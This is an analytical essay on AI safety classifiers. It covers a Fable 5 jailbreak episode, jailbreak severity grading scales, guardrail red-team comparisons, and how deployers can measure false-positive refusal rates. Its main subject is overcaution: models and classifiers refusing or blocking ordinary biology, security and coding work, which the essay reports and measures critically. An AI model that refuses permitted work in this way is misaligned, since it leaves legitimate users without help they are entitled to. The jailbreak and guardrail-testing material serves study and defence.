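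The shutdown also changed the provider's incentives. A harmless jailbreak had cost Anthropic nearly three weeks of sales of its best model, whereas false positives had annoyed some customers. A company that counts the risk of another shutdown as part of the harm from a miss will choose a lower threshold than the danger to the public would justify. Other providers could draw the same conclusion without having had a shutdown themselves. A company with a new product to sell might instead judge jailbreaks of that product too leniently, which is a good reason for somebody outside the company to have a say.

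### Who bears the cost

The margin hurt biologists and people who defend computer systems most. An anonymous biologist complained in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* that even the simplest biology questions could not reach Fable 5. The biologist warned that if regulators required the same restrictions on every new model, people could lose help with personal health problems and undergraduate coursework.

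Security researchers had similar complaints. One reported that "even asking for a code review" set off the safeguards, according to *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). In the same article, Suiche, who works at the security startup Tolmo, sided with Anthropic, arguing that it is better to catch too many people at release and relax the restrictions over time.

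Anthropic wrote that it had expected the false positives to frustrate users and had accepted them so that it could make the model's other capabilities widely available. It also promised to narrow the safeguards after launch and offered exemptions to some vetted users.

The strength of that reply depends on how quickly the provider narrows the block. A provider that gets few complaints from its largest customers might leave a "temporary" block in place for years. Anthropic did follow through. An update on 7 August greatly reduced biology fallbacks, and Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, allows some searching for vulnerabilities. Biologists waited about two months, and defenders nearly three, for the first large improvements. A deadline announced at launch would have let them plan for the wait.

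### Whether users can check that the margin is necessary

Cremieux's biologist also objected that outsiders can't inspect the tests behind the biology blocks. Anthropic names its risk evaluations in the system card, but the biologist could not find out what data they use, what the model's answers were or how Anthropic graded them. Without those details, users have to trust Anthropic's judgement that the danger is large enough to justify the blocks.

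To see whether such trust was reasonable, the biologist examined BioMysteryBench, a bioinformatics test that Anthropic had released to outside researchers, and reported several errors. One question asked which human organ a dataset came from, but the genes in it were from mice. This is weak evidence about the confidential evaluations, which other people may have written and checked more carefully. The biologist conceded that those evaluations might be fine and that some of the criticisms might be mistaken.

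Publishing the evaluations would help users judge how dangerous the model is, but not how wide the margin needs to be. To judge that, they would need to know how many more attacks Anthropic catches, and how many more benign requests it blocks, at its chosen threshold than at a higher one.

In July, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much it would cost an attacker to get four models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards on Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300. This is good evidence that Fable 5's safeguards were strong, but it doesn't show whether they would have held with a narrower margin. Comparing Fable 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol would help answer that only if someone also measured how often each model blocks harmless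 work.

### Whether weaker models could do the same work

Blocking a request prevents little harm if the attacker can get the answer from another model. Anthropic's own tests support this objection in the Amazon case. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit demonstration.

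Opus 4.8 also takes over when Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, so the new classifier stops Fable 5 from doing a task and passes it to another model that can do it. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may refuse, but if it answers, the block has inconvenienced a legitimate user without denying an attacker anything.

Some critics apply the same reasoning to whole models. *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that a UK group found OpenAI's latest public model just as powerful as Mythos, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners. The article also stresses the importance of the harness, the ordinary software that connects a model to tools and directs its work. If a good harness lets an attacker get similar results from a weaker model, blocking the stronger one achieves less.

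Anthropic replies that Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. On this view, the margin can include harmless requests because its purpose is to keep attackers away from dangerous abilities. This is reasonable while the model is well ahead of what attackers can already use. Once other models catch up, a provider that keeps the same margin still blocks benign work but prevents less harm.

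### Grading jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the Amazon technique was, and they had no common scale on which to settle it. On 30 June Anthropic announced that it was drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft grades a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
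- **Breadth** is how many different offensive tasks the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

In the July version, Anthropic adds the four scores to place the jailbreak on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the grade is CJS-0. Assessors may not lower the final grade, but they may raise it, for instance when no quick fix exists or the jailbreak is more dangerous in combination with others.

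A jailbreak's capability gain depends on when it occurs. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find it at that time would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero on capability gain now, because every scanner detects the flaw.

Such a grade could help a provider decide when to tighten a classifier. Anthropic commits to starting on preliminary fixes immediately for the most severe class of jailbreak, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid. A provider should then accept many new false positives and correct them later. For a jailbreak with a low grade, it could add the technique to its training data, test the retrained classifier on ordinary coding requests and release it once the number of extra false positives is acceptably low.

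Anthropic describes each CJS level as several times more serious than the one below. If "several" means five, a CJS-4 jailbreak is 125 (5³) times as serious as a CJS-1, so fixing it would justify about 125 times as many extra false positives.

The Amazon technique would probably have received a CJS-0, because weaker models could have produced every result in the report. With that rating, there would have been no case for an emergency change to the classifier. Anthropic wrote this scale just after arguing publicly that the same jailbreak was minor, so outsiders should check that the scale doesn't favour the company. But anyone with access can test its central criterion by giving the same task to other models and seeing whether they succeed. This is a better basis for a decision than two parties' opinions of how serious a jailbreak is.

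By December 2026 the proposal had become an industry draft, though not yet a working standard. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari, in *Explained*, lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among its members. The framework uses nearly the same four criteria, each with a score from 0 to 3, as Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes:

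| Criterion | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | no better than existing models and tools | about as capable of cyberattacks as a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | works for a single action or target | works across at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | needs an expert to steer it | lets a novice automate an attack with little effort |
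| Ease of discovery | needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity, the others measure likelihood, and together they give a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other scores can move the result. Tom's Hardware calls the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's July document but could not confirm that Anthropic was involved. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

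A shared grade also requires people to report jailbreaks. Anthropic opened a reporting programme for Fable 5. It is more open than most, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, because researchers need not sign a confidentiality agreement and may tell other affected companies. However, the programme does not pay researchers, and most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

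Even a reliable grade would measure only what an attacker gains from a jailbreak. A provider would still have to measure how many benign requests the fix would block. The moving baseline is also a problem. If assessors count poorly protected models among an attacker's existing tools, each new one lowers the grade of jailbreaks in other models, and careful providers would have less reason to fix them. Both drafts also cover only cybersecurity, so neither helps a provider decide how much to block in biology, where Fable 5's restrictions were broadest.

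## Testing a provider's figure on a deployer's own requests

A provider's published rate is an average over all its customers, and few deployers have the average mix of work. Suppose a classifier flags 30% of benign biology requests and 0.1% of other benign requests. If b is the share of a deployer's benign requests that concern biology, the deployer's false-positive rate is

f = b × 30% + (1 − b) × 0.1%.

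| Traffic | Biology share | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| All the provider's customers together | 1% | 0.4% |
| A health information service | 5% | 1.6% |
| A drug research service | 80% | 24.0% |

The provider's published false-positive rate of 0.4% and the drug research service's measured rate of 24% can both be correct, even though the classifier and threshold are the same. At the health service, biology requests account for 94% of the wrong flags, so staff who handle billing or appointments may never see one.

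If a deployer knew the classifier's false-positive rate for each subject, it could do this calculation without running a test. Providers seldom publish these rates, but outside testers have measured some of them.

### Outside measurements of Fable 5

Artificial Analysis (2026) measured an 8% fallback rate for Fable 5, and most of those fallbacks came from science questions. On GDPval-AA, a set of real-world work tasks, it saw fallback on only 2%. Other tests gave far higher rates. Some of those in the table come from *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, and the results for Fable 5.1 come from Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

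| Test | Model | Tasks with a fallback or refusal | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (work tasks) | Fable 5 | 2% | Artificial Analysis |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | Fable 5 | 9% | Artificial Analysis |
| Agents' Last Exam (long tasks for agents) | Fable 5 | about 35% | *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* |
| ProgramBench | Fable 5 | 100% | *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* |
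| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | Fable 5.1 | 8.6% (23 of 267) | Vals AI |
| SRE Bench (keeping online services running) | Fable 5.1 | 74.4% (195 of 262) | Vals AI |

A tester's overall score can hide these differences. In June, Vals AI scored Fable 5 once with Opus 4.8 answering the flagged questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5's score on the overall index barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the graduate-level GPQA questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. The second method removes only Opus 4.8's correct answers, so the safeguards must have stopped Fable 5 on at least 37.6% of the GPQA Diamond questions.

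Even the subject of a request only roughly predicts whether it will be refused. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of cybersecurity questions, whereas Endor Labs, a security company, saw none on 200 security-relevant coding tasks. By the rule of three, the refusal rate on tasks like Endor Labs' is probably below 1.5%. The two testers must have asked for quite different kinds of security work.

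The most detailed results for biology come from LatchBio, a biology software company that ran Fable 5.1 on its own benchmarks 10,552 times in September. The model refused nearly every task on pathogens, such as how a virus escapes immunity, and all of the long tasks. It also refused some work with less obvious risks, such as judging how a person's genetic variants affect their response to a drug. It never refused a task about zebrafish or mice, and seldom refused to write routine data-processing code. A zebrafish laboratory and a virology laboratory would therefore measure very different refusal rates on their own biology requests.

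The harness also had a large effect on refusal rates. On one benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% of the time in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Opus 5 refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi on every benchmark outside biosecurity. LatchBio doesn't explain this, but harnesses send different instructions and lead the model to open different files, and the classifiers read much of that text.

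These results are consistent with Anthropic's August cut in biology fallbacks, which mainly helped with everyday health and educational questions. Anthropic wrote at the time that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research. However, the June measurements are of a biology classifier that Anthropic has since replaced.

Individual reports can be more extreme than any benchmark, but one person's account isn't enough to estimate a false-positive rate. According to The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, the disease-modelling researcher Mike Famulare saw Fable 5 fall back on the first turn of essentially every Claude Code session, even when he typed "Hello". Coding tools usually send instructions and project details along with the user's words, so the classifier may have reacted to that added text.

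### Why a refusal rate alone misranks models

A deployer choosing between providers also needs to know which requests a model refuses. RefusalBench, by Weidener and Brkić, distinguishes these requests better than most tests because it sets the same protein-design task for benign, borderline and dual-use targets. Its 141 prompts form 47 groups of three, with one prompt for each type of target. The benign target is a human protein with no biosecurity flag. The borderline target comes from an organism that requires a high-containment laboratory or is on a World Health Organization priority list. The dual-use target is a toxin or comes from a pathogen under strict controls. Since the task stays the same within a group, differences in refusal should come from the target.

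The researchers ran each prompt five times on every model. They also wrote 15 control prompts in which the user asks for harmful procedures without giving a medical or defensive reason. They think a well-aligned model should refuse at least 95% of these.

| Model | Overall refusal rate (without controls) | Benign | Dual-use | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
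| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 20.7% | 4.3% | 42.1% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |

Models with higher overall refusal rates did not always refuse more of the controls, which were plainly harmful prompts. Kimi K2.6's overall refusal rate was twice Grok 4.20's, but both refused every control, and most of Kimi's extra refusals were on benign and borderline prompts. GPT-5.4 Mini refused more than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview overall, but it answered about nine in ten controls, while Gemini answered one in 25.

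The refusal rate can also rise without any gain in safety on the prompts tested. The overall rate rose from 75.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 90.9% for Opus 4.7. Both versions refused every dual-use prompt and every control, so the whole increase came from benign and borderline prompts. The higher false-positive rate lowered Youden's J from 0.667 to 0.234. Opus 4.7 may be harder to jailbreak, but RefusalBench does not test that.

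Youden's J also depends on which prompts the model should refuse. Weidener and Brkić mainly count the dual-use prompts as the ones to refuse, which gives Grok 0.787 and Gemini 0.132. Counting the controls instead gives Grok 0.970 and Gemini 0.922. A vaccine laboratory, whose ordinary work is dual-use, might conclude that Gemini suits it much better. But Gemini fully answered only 16.2% of the dual-use prompts, the same share as Grok. It answered another 64.3% partially, leaving out something of substance, which a deployer would miss if it counted only outright refusals.

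Refusal rates also varied by task. With harmless human proteins as targets, the four Claude models together refused 10.1% of prompts about predicting a protein's structure and 83.6% of those about designing an enzyme. Whether 83.6% is a false-positive rate depends on the rule for which prompts should be refused. Weidener and Brkić call a prompt benign because of its target, but a provider may restrict the task itself, as Anthropic does with molecular design.

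### Prompts written to look dangerous

Public over-refusal test sets are an inexpensive alternative to a deployer's own test. The best known is XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones on the surface. Such a set might include a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. OR-Bench applies the same idea to 80,000 automatically generated prompts. Both measure how easily alarming words or topics trigger refusals of harmless requests.

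That makes them good at exposing crude safety training. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained the small model Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. Its average rate of unsafe answers on three general safety benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but its refusals on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%. The model had largely learned to refuse anything that looked risky, which the safety benchmarks alone would not have revealed.

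A 74% refusal rate on XSTest does not mean that the model would refuse 74% of ordinary harmless requests. The makers of such a set select prompts because they look dangerous, and few everyday requests do. Suppose 0.2% of a deployer's benign requests contain misleading cues of this kind, and a classifier flags 20% of those and 0.05% of the rest. The everyday false-positive rate is

0.002 × 20% + 0.998 × 0.05% ≈ 0.09%.

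A test set made up entirely of such prompts would give 20%, more than 200 times as much.

For some deployers, the provider's figure is too low, because a test set of short, general questions contains no gene sequences, security logs or half-finished analyses. When LatchBio's tasks outside biosecurity triggered a refusal, the model had usually already started work. It had typically run four commands, and in 40% of these cases it had opened a common type of file for biological data. A one-line prompt would not have reproduced those conditions. Providers can also train on a public test set, which may improve the score more than the product.

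XSTest is too small to measure low rates, since one refusal in 250 is already 0.4%. It is best used to compare a model with its previous version, because a jump from 2% to 74% is unmistakable.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

A deployer has to replay its own requests through the classifier to get a false-positive rate that applies to its users. It should draw them at random from recent logs. If it asks staff to suggest examples instead, they will remember the requests that caused trouble. The result will then overstate the rate, as XSTest does, because too many of the examples are ones the classifier is likely to flag wrongly.

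Each replay should include the deployer's instructions, earlier turns, attached files and anything else the product sends. When Weidener and Brkić changed only the system instructions, refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Claude models they tested and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for three models from other providers. The larger variation was largely due to one version of the instructions, which told the model to refuse when in doubt. Deployers should test an agent on whole jobs, in the harness its users will have.

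Before testing with a new provider, a deployer should check how long the provider keeps the data. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have retained the private questions for 30 days. A hospital testing with patients' records has at least as much reason to be careful.

If one subject is likely to cause most of the flags, sampling more of it gives a more precise estimate. For the health service with 5% biology requests and a true rate of 1.6%, a simple random sample of 2,000 benign requests estimates that rate to within about 0.55 percentage points. If the service instead tests 1,000 biology requests and 1,000 others, then weights the two results by 5% and 95%, the margin shrinks to about 0.23 points.

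People who work in the field should then label the requests, because a general reader may not recognise a standard laboratory procedure. For each request, they need only say whether it is legitimate in their work and whether the provider's published rule allows it. Their answers separate cases where the classifier misapplied the rule from cases where the deployer disagrees with the rule. Weidener and Brkić, who used AI models to classify the responses in their study, acknowledge that only independent experts could judge whether refusals of the borderline prompts were warranted.

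Labelling 2,000 requests is expensive, but a deployer with very little harmful traffic can have labellers read every flagged request and only, say, 200 of the others. The labellers need to see the two groups shuffled together, without the classifier's decisions, because someone who knows that a request was flagged will look for something wrong with it. If all 200 are benign, the deployer can treat nearly all the unflagged requests as benign when it calculates the false-positive rate.

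Replaying thousands of biology questions in an afternoon could trigger OpenAI's account-wide checks and change the test's result. A deployer should tell the provider beforehand and spread the requests over several days. The deployer should not send deliberately harmful prompts, such as RefusalBench's controls, without the provider's permission.

### Separating classifier blocks from the model's refusals

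A classifier's false-positive rate should include only classifier blocks, not the model's own refusals. On Anthropic's models, only a classifier block sets the `stop_reason` field to "refusal", according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. To find the model's own refusals, a person or another model has to read the answers.

The documentation isn't entirely consistent, however. In a billing guide for Fable 5, Anthropic writes that both kinds of refusal set the field to "refusal", and that the `category` field identifies the classifier responsible. Recording both fields is therefore safest. Anthropic also leaves the category empty for refusals that fit none of its named categories, so a person needs to read refusals without a category to tell which kind they are.

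Ordinary error monitoring will miss blocked requests, because they return the same success code as answered ones and appear among the successes in a batch. A deployer that watches only for errors could have a block rate of 20% and not notice.

Fallback complicates the count further. For about an hour after a flagged conversation falls back to another model, Anthropic's system can send later turns straight to that model. Those turns carry no mark of a refusal, even though the user isn't getting the model the deployer requested. Repeating the same conversation within the hour may also skip the classifier on the original model. For a test, the simplest solution is to switch fallback off and start a new conversation each time. In normal use, the deployer can count fallbacks from the usage record, which lists the models that handled each request.

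If a tester continues a conversation without removing a refused turn, that turn leads to further refusals, and one false positive becomes several. Counting only the first block in each conversation keeps the repeats from inflating the false-positive count.

### How many requests the test needs

Suppose a provider publishes a false-positive rate of 0.5%, and a deployer suspects that its own rate is 1%. For each sample size, the table gives the smallest number of flags that would be strong evidence against 0.5%, meaning that a true rate of 0.5% would have less than a 5% chance of producing that many or more. The last column gives the chance of getting at least that many flags if the true rate is 1%.

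| Benign requests | Flags expected at 0.5% | Flags expected at 1% | Flags needed as evidence | Chance of detecting a 1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.5 | 5 | 6 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 54% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 20 | 16 | 84% |
| 4,000 | 20 | 40 | 29 | 97% |

With 500 requests, the deployer would probably fail to notice that its rate was double the published one. About 2,000 requests is a sensible minimum. Comparing two providers takes more because both rates are uncertain. To tell 0.5% from 1% with 80% reliability, the deployer needs about 4,700 separate requests for each provider.

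Much smaller samples are enough when the rate is high. If a virology laboratory sends 100 requests and the classifier blocks 30, the 95% interval runs from about 22% to 40%. That range is wide, but it shows that a published average of 0.5% does not apply to this laboratory.

The deployer should report an interval with every result. For 20 flags in 2,000 requests, the Wilson interval, a standard method that works well for small proportions, runs from 0.65% to 1.5%.

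Repeating each request shows whether the outcome is stable, but repeats can't replace new requests. Let m be the number of runs per request, N the total number of results, and ρ the correlation between runs of the same request (1 if they always agree, 0 if they are unrelated). The results are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent requests. With 400 requests, five runs each and a correlation of 0.8, the 2,000 results are worth only about 476.

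In RefusalBench, Weidener and Brkić give a 95% interval of 70.8% to 81.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 on benign prompts. That interval treats the 235 results as independent, but they come from running each of 47 prompts five times. If all five runs of a prompt always agreed, the interval would widen to about 63% to 86%.

As a practical compromise, a deployer can calculate the rate from one run of each request, then repeat only the flagged ones a few times. If half of them pass on a second attempt, the product can retry flagged requests, but if none do, retrying only adds delay.

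### Retesting after an update

A provider can change its classifiers at any time without changing the model's name. A test by Mercor, a company that evaluates AI models on professional work, suggests that an update can make things worse for some deployers and not affect others.

Mercor reran its benchmarks after Fable 5 returned in July with a new cybersecurity classifier. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the model scored roughly 10 percentage points lower on software engineering than it had in June. Almost all of the loss came from tasks that involve diagnosing faults from a running system's data, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. On tasks that connect pieces of software, it fell only from 61.33% to 59.33%. On professional-services tasks, the model solved 243 of 480, down from 246. Mercor didn't measure how many requests were blocked, so something other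 than the classifier may have contributed to the drop, but Anthropic had warned of more false positives in debugging.

To detect such a change, a deployer can keep a fixed set of requests and replay it after every announced update, and perhaps monthly in between. Using the same requests each time makes the test more sensitive, because only those with a changed outcome matter. Suppose six outcomes change after an update, all from allowed to flagged. If the update had made no real difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all six going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. When an update doubles the rate from 0.5% to 1% only by adding flags, replaying 1,600 requests is enough to detect it about 80% of the time, while comparing two separate samples would take 4,700 requests in each. The advantage shrinks if the classifier often gives different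 verdicts on the same request.

The fixed set also helps explain changes in live traffic. If blocks in the product suddenly double but the fixed set gives the same result, the users' requests have probably changed. If blocks on the fixed set rise as well, the provider has probably changed something, and the deployer has specific examples to send with its complaint. The set needs some new requests every few months, or it will stop resembling what users ask.

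## What deployers can set themselves and what they must negotiate

A deployer that finds too many false positives in its own tests can sometimes reduce them by changing a setting. Cloud platforms let customers adjust filters for everyday harms such as hate speech and sexual content. The classifiers that guard against weapons work and cyberattacks have no such setting. The deployer has to ask the provider for an exemption from those, and the provider usually wants something in return.

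### Filters with adjustable settings

Microsoft's Azure, Google's Gemini API and Amazon Bedrock sell access to models along with filters that sort text into categories of harm. The deployer chooses how much to block in each category. The table describes the services as of 2025. Defaults change, so a deployer should check the current ones.

| Service | What the deployer sets | Default in 2025 | Limit on loosening |
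|---|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI | the severity at which to block: low, medium or high | block medium and high | switching a filter off needed Microsoft's approval |
| Gemini API | the probability of harm at which to block: low, medium or high | no blocking in the adjustable categories on newer models | Google always blocked some content, such as material that endangers children |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | filter strength: none, low, medium or high | no guardrail until the deployer creates one | the deployer could set any category to none |

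On many platforms "low" is the strictest filter setting because it means a low tolerance for risk, but on Bedrock it means low filter strength, which blocks the least. A deployer that copies its settings from one service to another could end up with the opposite of what it wanted.

Azure and Gemini also set thresholds on different measures, with Azure using the severity of the content and Gemini using the probability that it is harmful. The expected harm from letting content through depends on both. A 5% chance of a real threat of violence may matter more than a certain but mild insult, yet a filter that blocks only high-probability text would block the insult and allow the threat. A deployer that loosens such a filter should check the worst text it now allows as well as the amount.

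When a deployer thinks one of Azure's filters has blocked text by mistake, Microsoft recommends first checking the text against its written definitions of each category. The deployer can then try a different severity threshold or build a custom category for its own policy. If neither works, it can send Microsoft's support team the text, its context, the reason given for the block and the adjustments already tried. Microsoft treats an error that persists after these adjustments as a likely problem with the model or the policy definition, which customer settings can't fix.

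An older comparison shows how much these filters could differ. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, from Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested three unnamed cloud platforms in work completed before 10 March 2025. Each platform ran the same underlying model with every filter at its strictest setting. The researchers sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreak prompts that had worked in earlier tests.

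| Platform | Harmless prompts blocked on input | Jailbreak prompts blocked on input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (0.1%) | 65 (53%) |
| 2 | 6 (0.6%) | 112 (91%) |
| 3 | 131 (13.1%) | 114 (92%) |

Platform 3 blocked 125 more harmless prompts than Platform 2. It caught only two more attacks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of Platform 3's 131 false positives, 95 were mathematics questions and 25 were requests to review code. Every platform wrongly blocked at least one code review request.

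The 13.1% rate is from the strictest setting. Unit 42 did not test looser ones, so a deployer on Platform 3 might have removed most of those false positives without losing many correct detections. The results are too old to guide a purchase today, and Palo Alto Networks sells competing security products. But the results show that a strict setting on one platform can produce over a hundred times as many false positives as a strict setting on another.

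### Classifiers and account checks that deployers cannot adjust

Loosening a cloud platform's filter does not change the model provider's own classifiers. When Anthropic introduced stronger weapons safeguards in 2025, it committed to keeping its real-time classifiers consistent wherever customers buy the model. A hospital that buys Claude through Bedrock is therefore subject to the same classifiers as one that buys it directly from Anthropic.

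Companies that build products on Claude can't switch those classifiers off for their users either. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, tells users in *Cyber Safeguards* that the blocks come from Anthropic's API. Users who want an exemption have to apply to Anthropic, which sets all the terms. Cursor only displays the application and the controls.

OpenAI's account checks are also outside the deployer's control. OpenAI sorts requests by risk, and if an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high level, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue beyond a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. A deployer with thousands of users therefore has about a week from the warning to find out who sent the requests, decide whether they were legitimate and respond.

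Deployers can reduce this danger by attaching a stable code for each end user, such as a scrambled email address, to every request. But if OpenAI is highly confident that a user has broken its rules, it blocks that user's code completely, and it currently has no way to unblock individual codes. It also expects deployers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

Suppose a tutoring company has 20,000 users, and OpenAI wrongly blocks one in 10,000 of them each year, or two users. If the company doesn't use labels, all 20,000 might lose access because of those two. Labels limit the loss to the two users, though they may lose access permanently. Labelling is clearly better for the company, but it should still have another model ready for anyone OpenAI blocks by mistake. The risk is highest in subjects such as toxicology, because OpenAI lists suspicious biology and chemistry activity as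 grounds for a block.

### Why a provider can block less for vetted users

Vetting users changes how likely a request is to be harmful before a classifier reads it. If the odds that a requester is malicious are o, and malicious people send a given kind of request L times as often as legitimate people do, then the odds that such a request came from a malicious person are o × L.

Suppose one requester in 10,000 is malicious, and requests for exploit code are 100 times as common among malicious people. Such a request then has about a 1% chance of being harmful, and a provider with a cutoff of 0.1% should block it. If vetting reduces the malicious share to one in a million, that chance falls to about 0.01%, and the provider should allow the request.

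Stolen accounts can undo this. If thieves control one vetted account in 10,000, the odds return to their original level, and each stolen account now gives access to more dangerous help. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic reports misuse that involved credentials stolen from its enterprise customers. Providers therefore have good reason to ask about account security and to keep monitoring users after verifying their identities.

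Anthropic's 2025 exemptions already followed this pattern. Anthropic kept monitoring the organisations it had vetted and reserved the right to switch the classifiers back on if it saw misuse or work outside the exemption.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

The Cyber Verification Program began with a single level of access, described in *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!*, an approval letter from 2 September 2026 that its recipient published. At that level, Anthropic no longer blocks basic penetration testing, red teaming (simulated attacks on an organisation) and bug bounty work (finding flaws for a reward) by default. It still blocks ransomware, mass data theft and the infrastructure attackers use to control hacked computers. The approval covers one organisation account, so staff who sign in through another account get the ordinary safeguards.

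In October, Anthropic divided the programme into three tiers, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it allows | incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | attack tests on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | organisations and individuals | organisations only | organisations only, reviewed with the US government |
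| Approved users | no default limit | up to 75 | up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | two days | two weeks, though reviews were taking longer | none |

All three tiers include Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. A deployer that wants fewer blocks than it gets with Fable can therefore switch to Mythos.

In return, individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Applicants for Defense Access confirm that they use multi-factor login and replace their access keys at least every seven days, with stricter rules from 15 December 2026. Red Team applicants also need background checks, company-controlled devices and evidence of their work, such as an accreditation or a redacted test report. Anthropic requires data retention in every tier to look for misuse. Organisations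 that already have an exemption from retention for Fable or Mythos can keep it for internal work.

Customers of security products may be the largest of several groups the programme leaves out. By default, an approved company may use its access only on its own code and systems. It can apply separately to run a service in which its staff operate the model and customers see only finished work, or to offer a defensive product whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic isn't yet accepting applications for products whose users can write their own prompts, so a company that offers a security chatbot can't pass its exemption on to the chatbot's users.

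New and very small firms have trouble getting the offensive tiers. A penetration-testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. Freelancers, however experienced, can apply only for Defense Access. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists further reasons for refusal, including a country's legal environment and the risk that someone could force a company to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police.

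Some customers are excluded for reasons unrelated to risk. Bedrock does not yet support human review of safety flags, which the programme normally requires, so the only Bedrock customers who can join are those already exempt from data retention. A company that agreed to let Anthropic keep its data would have to use another platform to join.

These decisions also affect competition. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes AI companies as a new centre of power, since they help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. If two security firms compete for a client and only one has an exemption, the provider's vetting may affect who wins. Refused applicants can reapply after seven days, preferably with better evidence, but the same provider judges the new application.

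### When an exemption is the wrong remedy

Some users think they shouldn't need an exemption. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a project. Claude Code found a flaw with a one-line fix, but a safeguard then stopped the work. The engineer objected to the exemption programme's waiting time, ID check and data retention, and finished the repair with a Chinese model with downloadable weights.

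Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, which weakens the objection to waiting, although two days is still a nuisance for a one-line fix. The engineer's main complaint is stronger. Anthropic tells users that they don't need the programme to review code or patch known issues. If the engineer was doing only that, the classifier made an error under Anthropic's own rule. The right remedy is then to improve the classifier rather than send users to an exemption programme, where they must provide their passport and data because of the provider's mistake.

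An exemption won't remove every error. It moves the boundary of what the classifier blocks, so mistakes near the old boundary should mostly disappear, but new ones can appear near the new boundary. For example, the classifier may block a penetration tester's harmless script because it looks like ransomware. Anthropic warns approved users to expect some wrongful blocks and gives them a form to report them.

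### Access for biologists

The cybersecurity programme does not loosen any biology safeguards. Anthropic's separate Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos with safeguards designed for research and development. Anthropic enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government around the September launch of Fable 5.1, when Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. By November, life-sciences researchers could apply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

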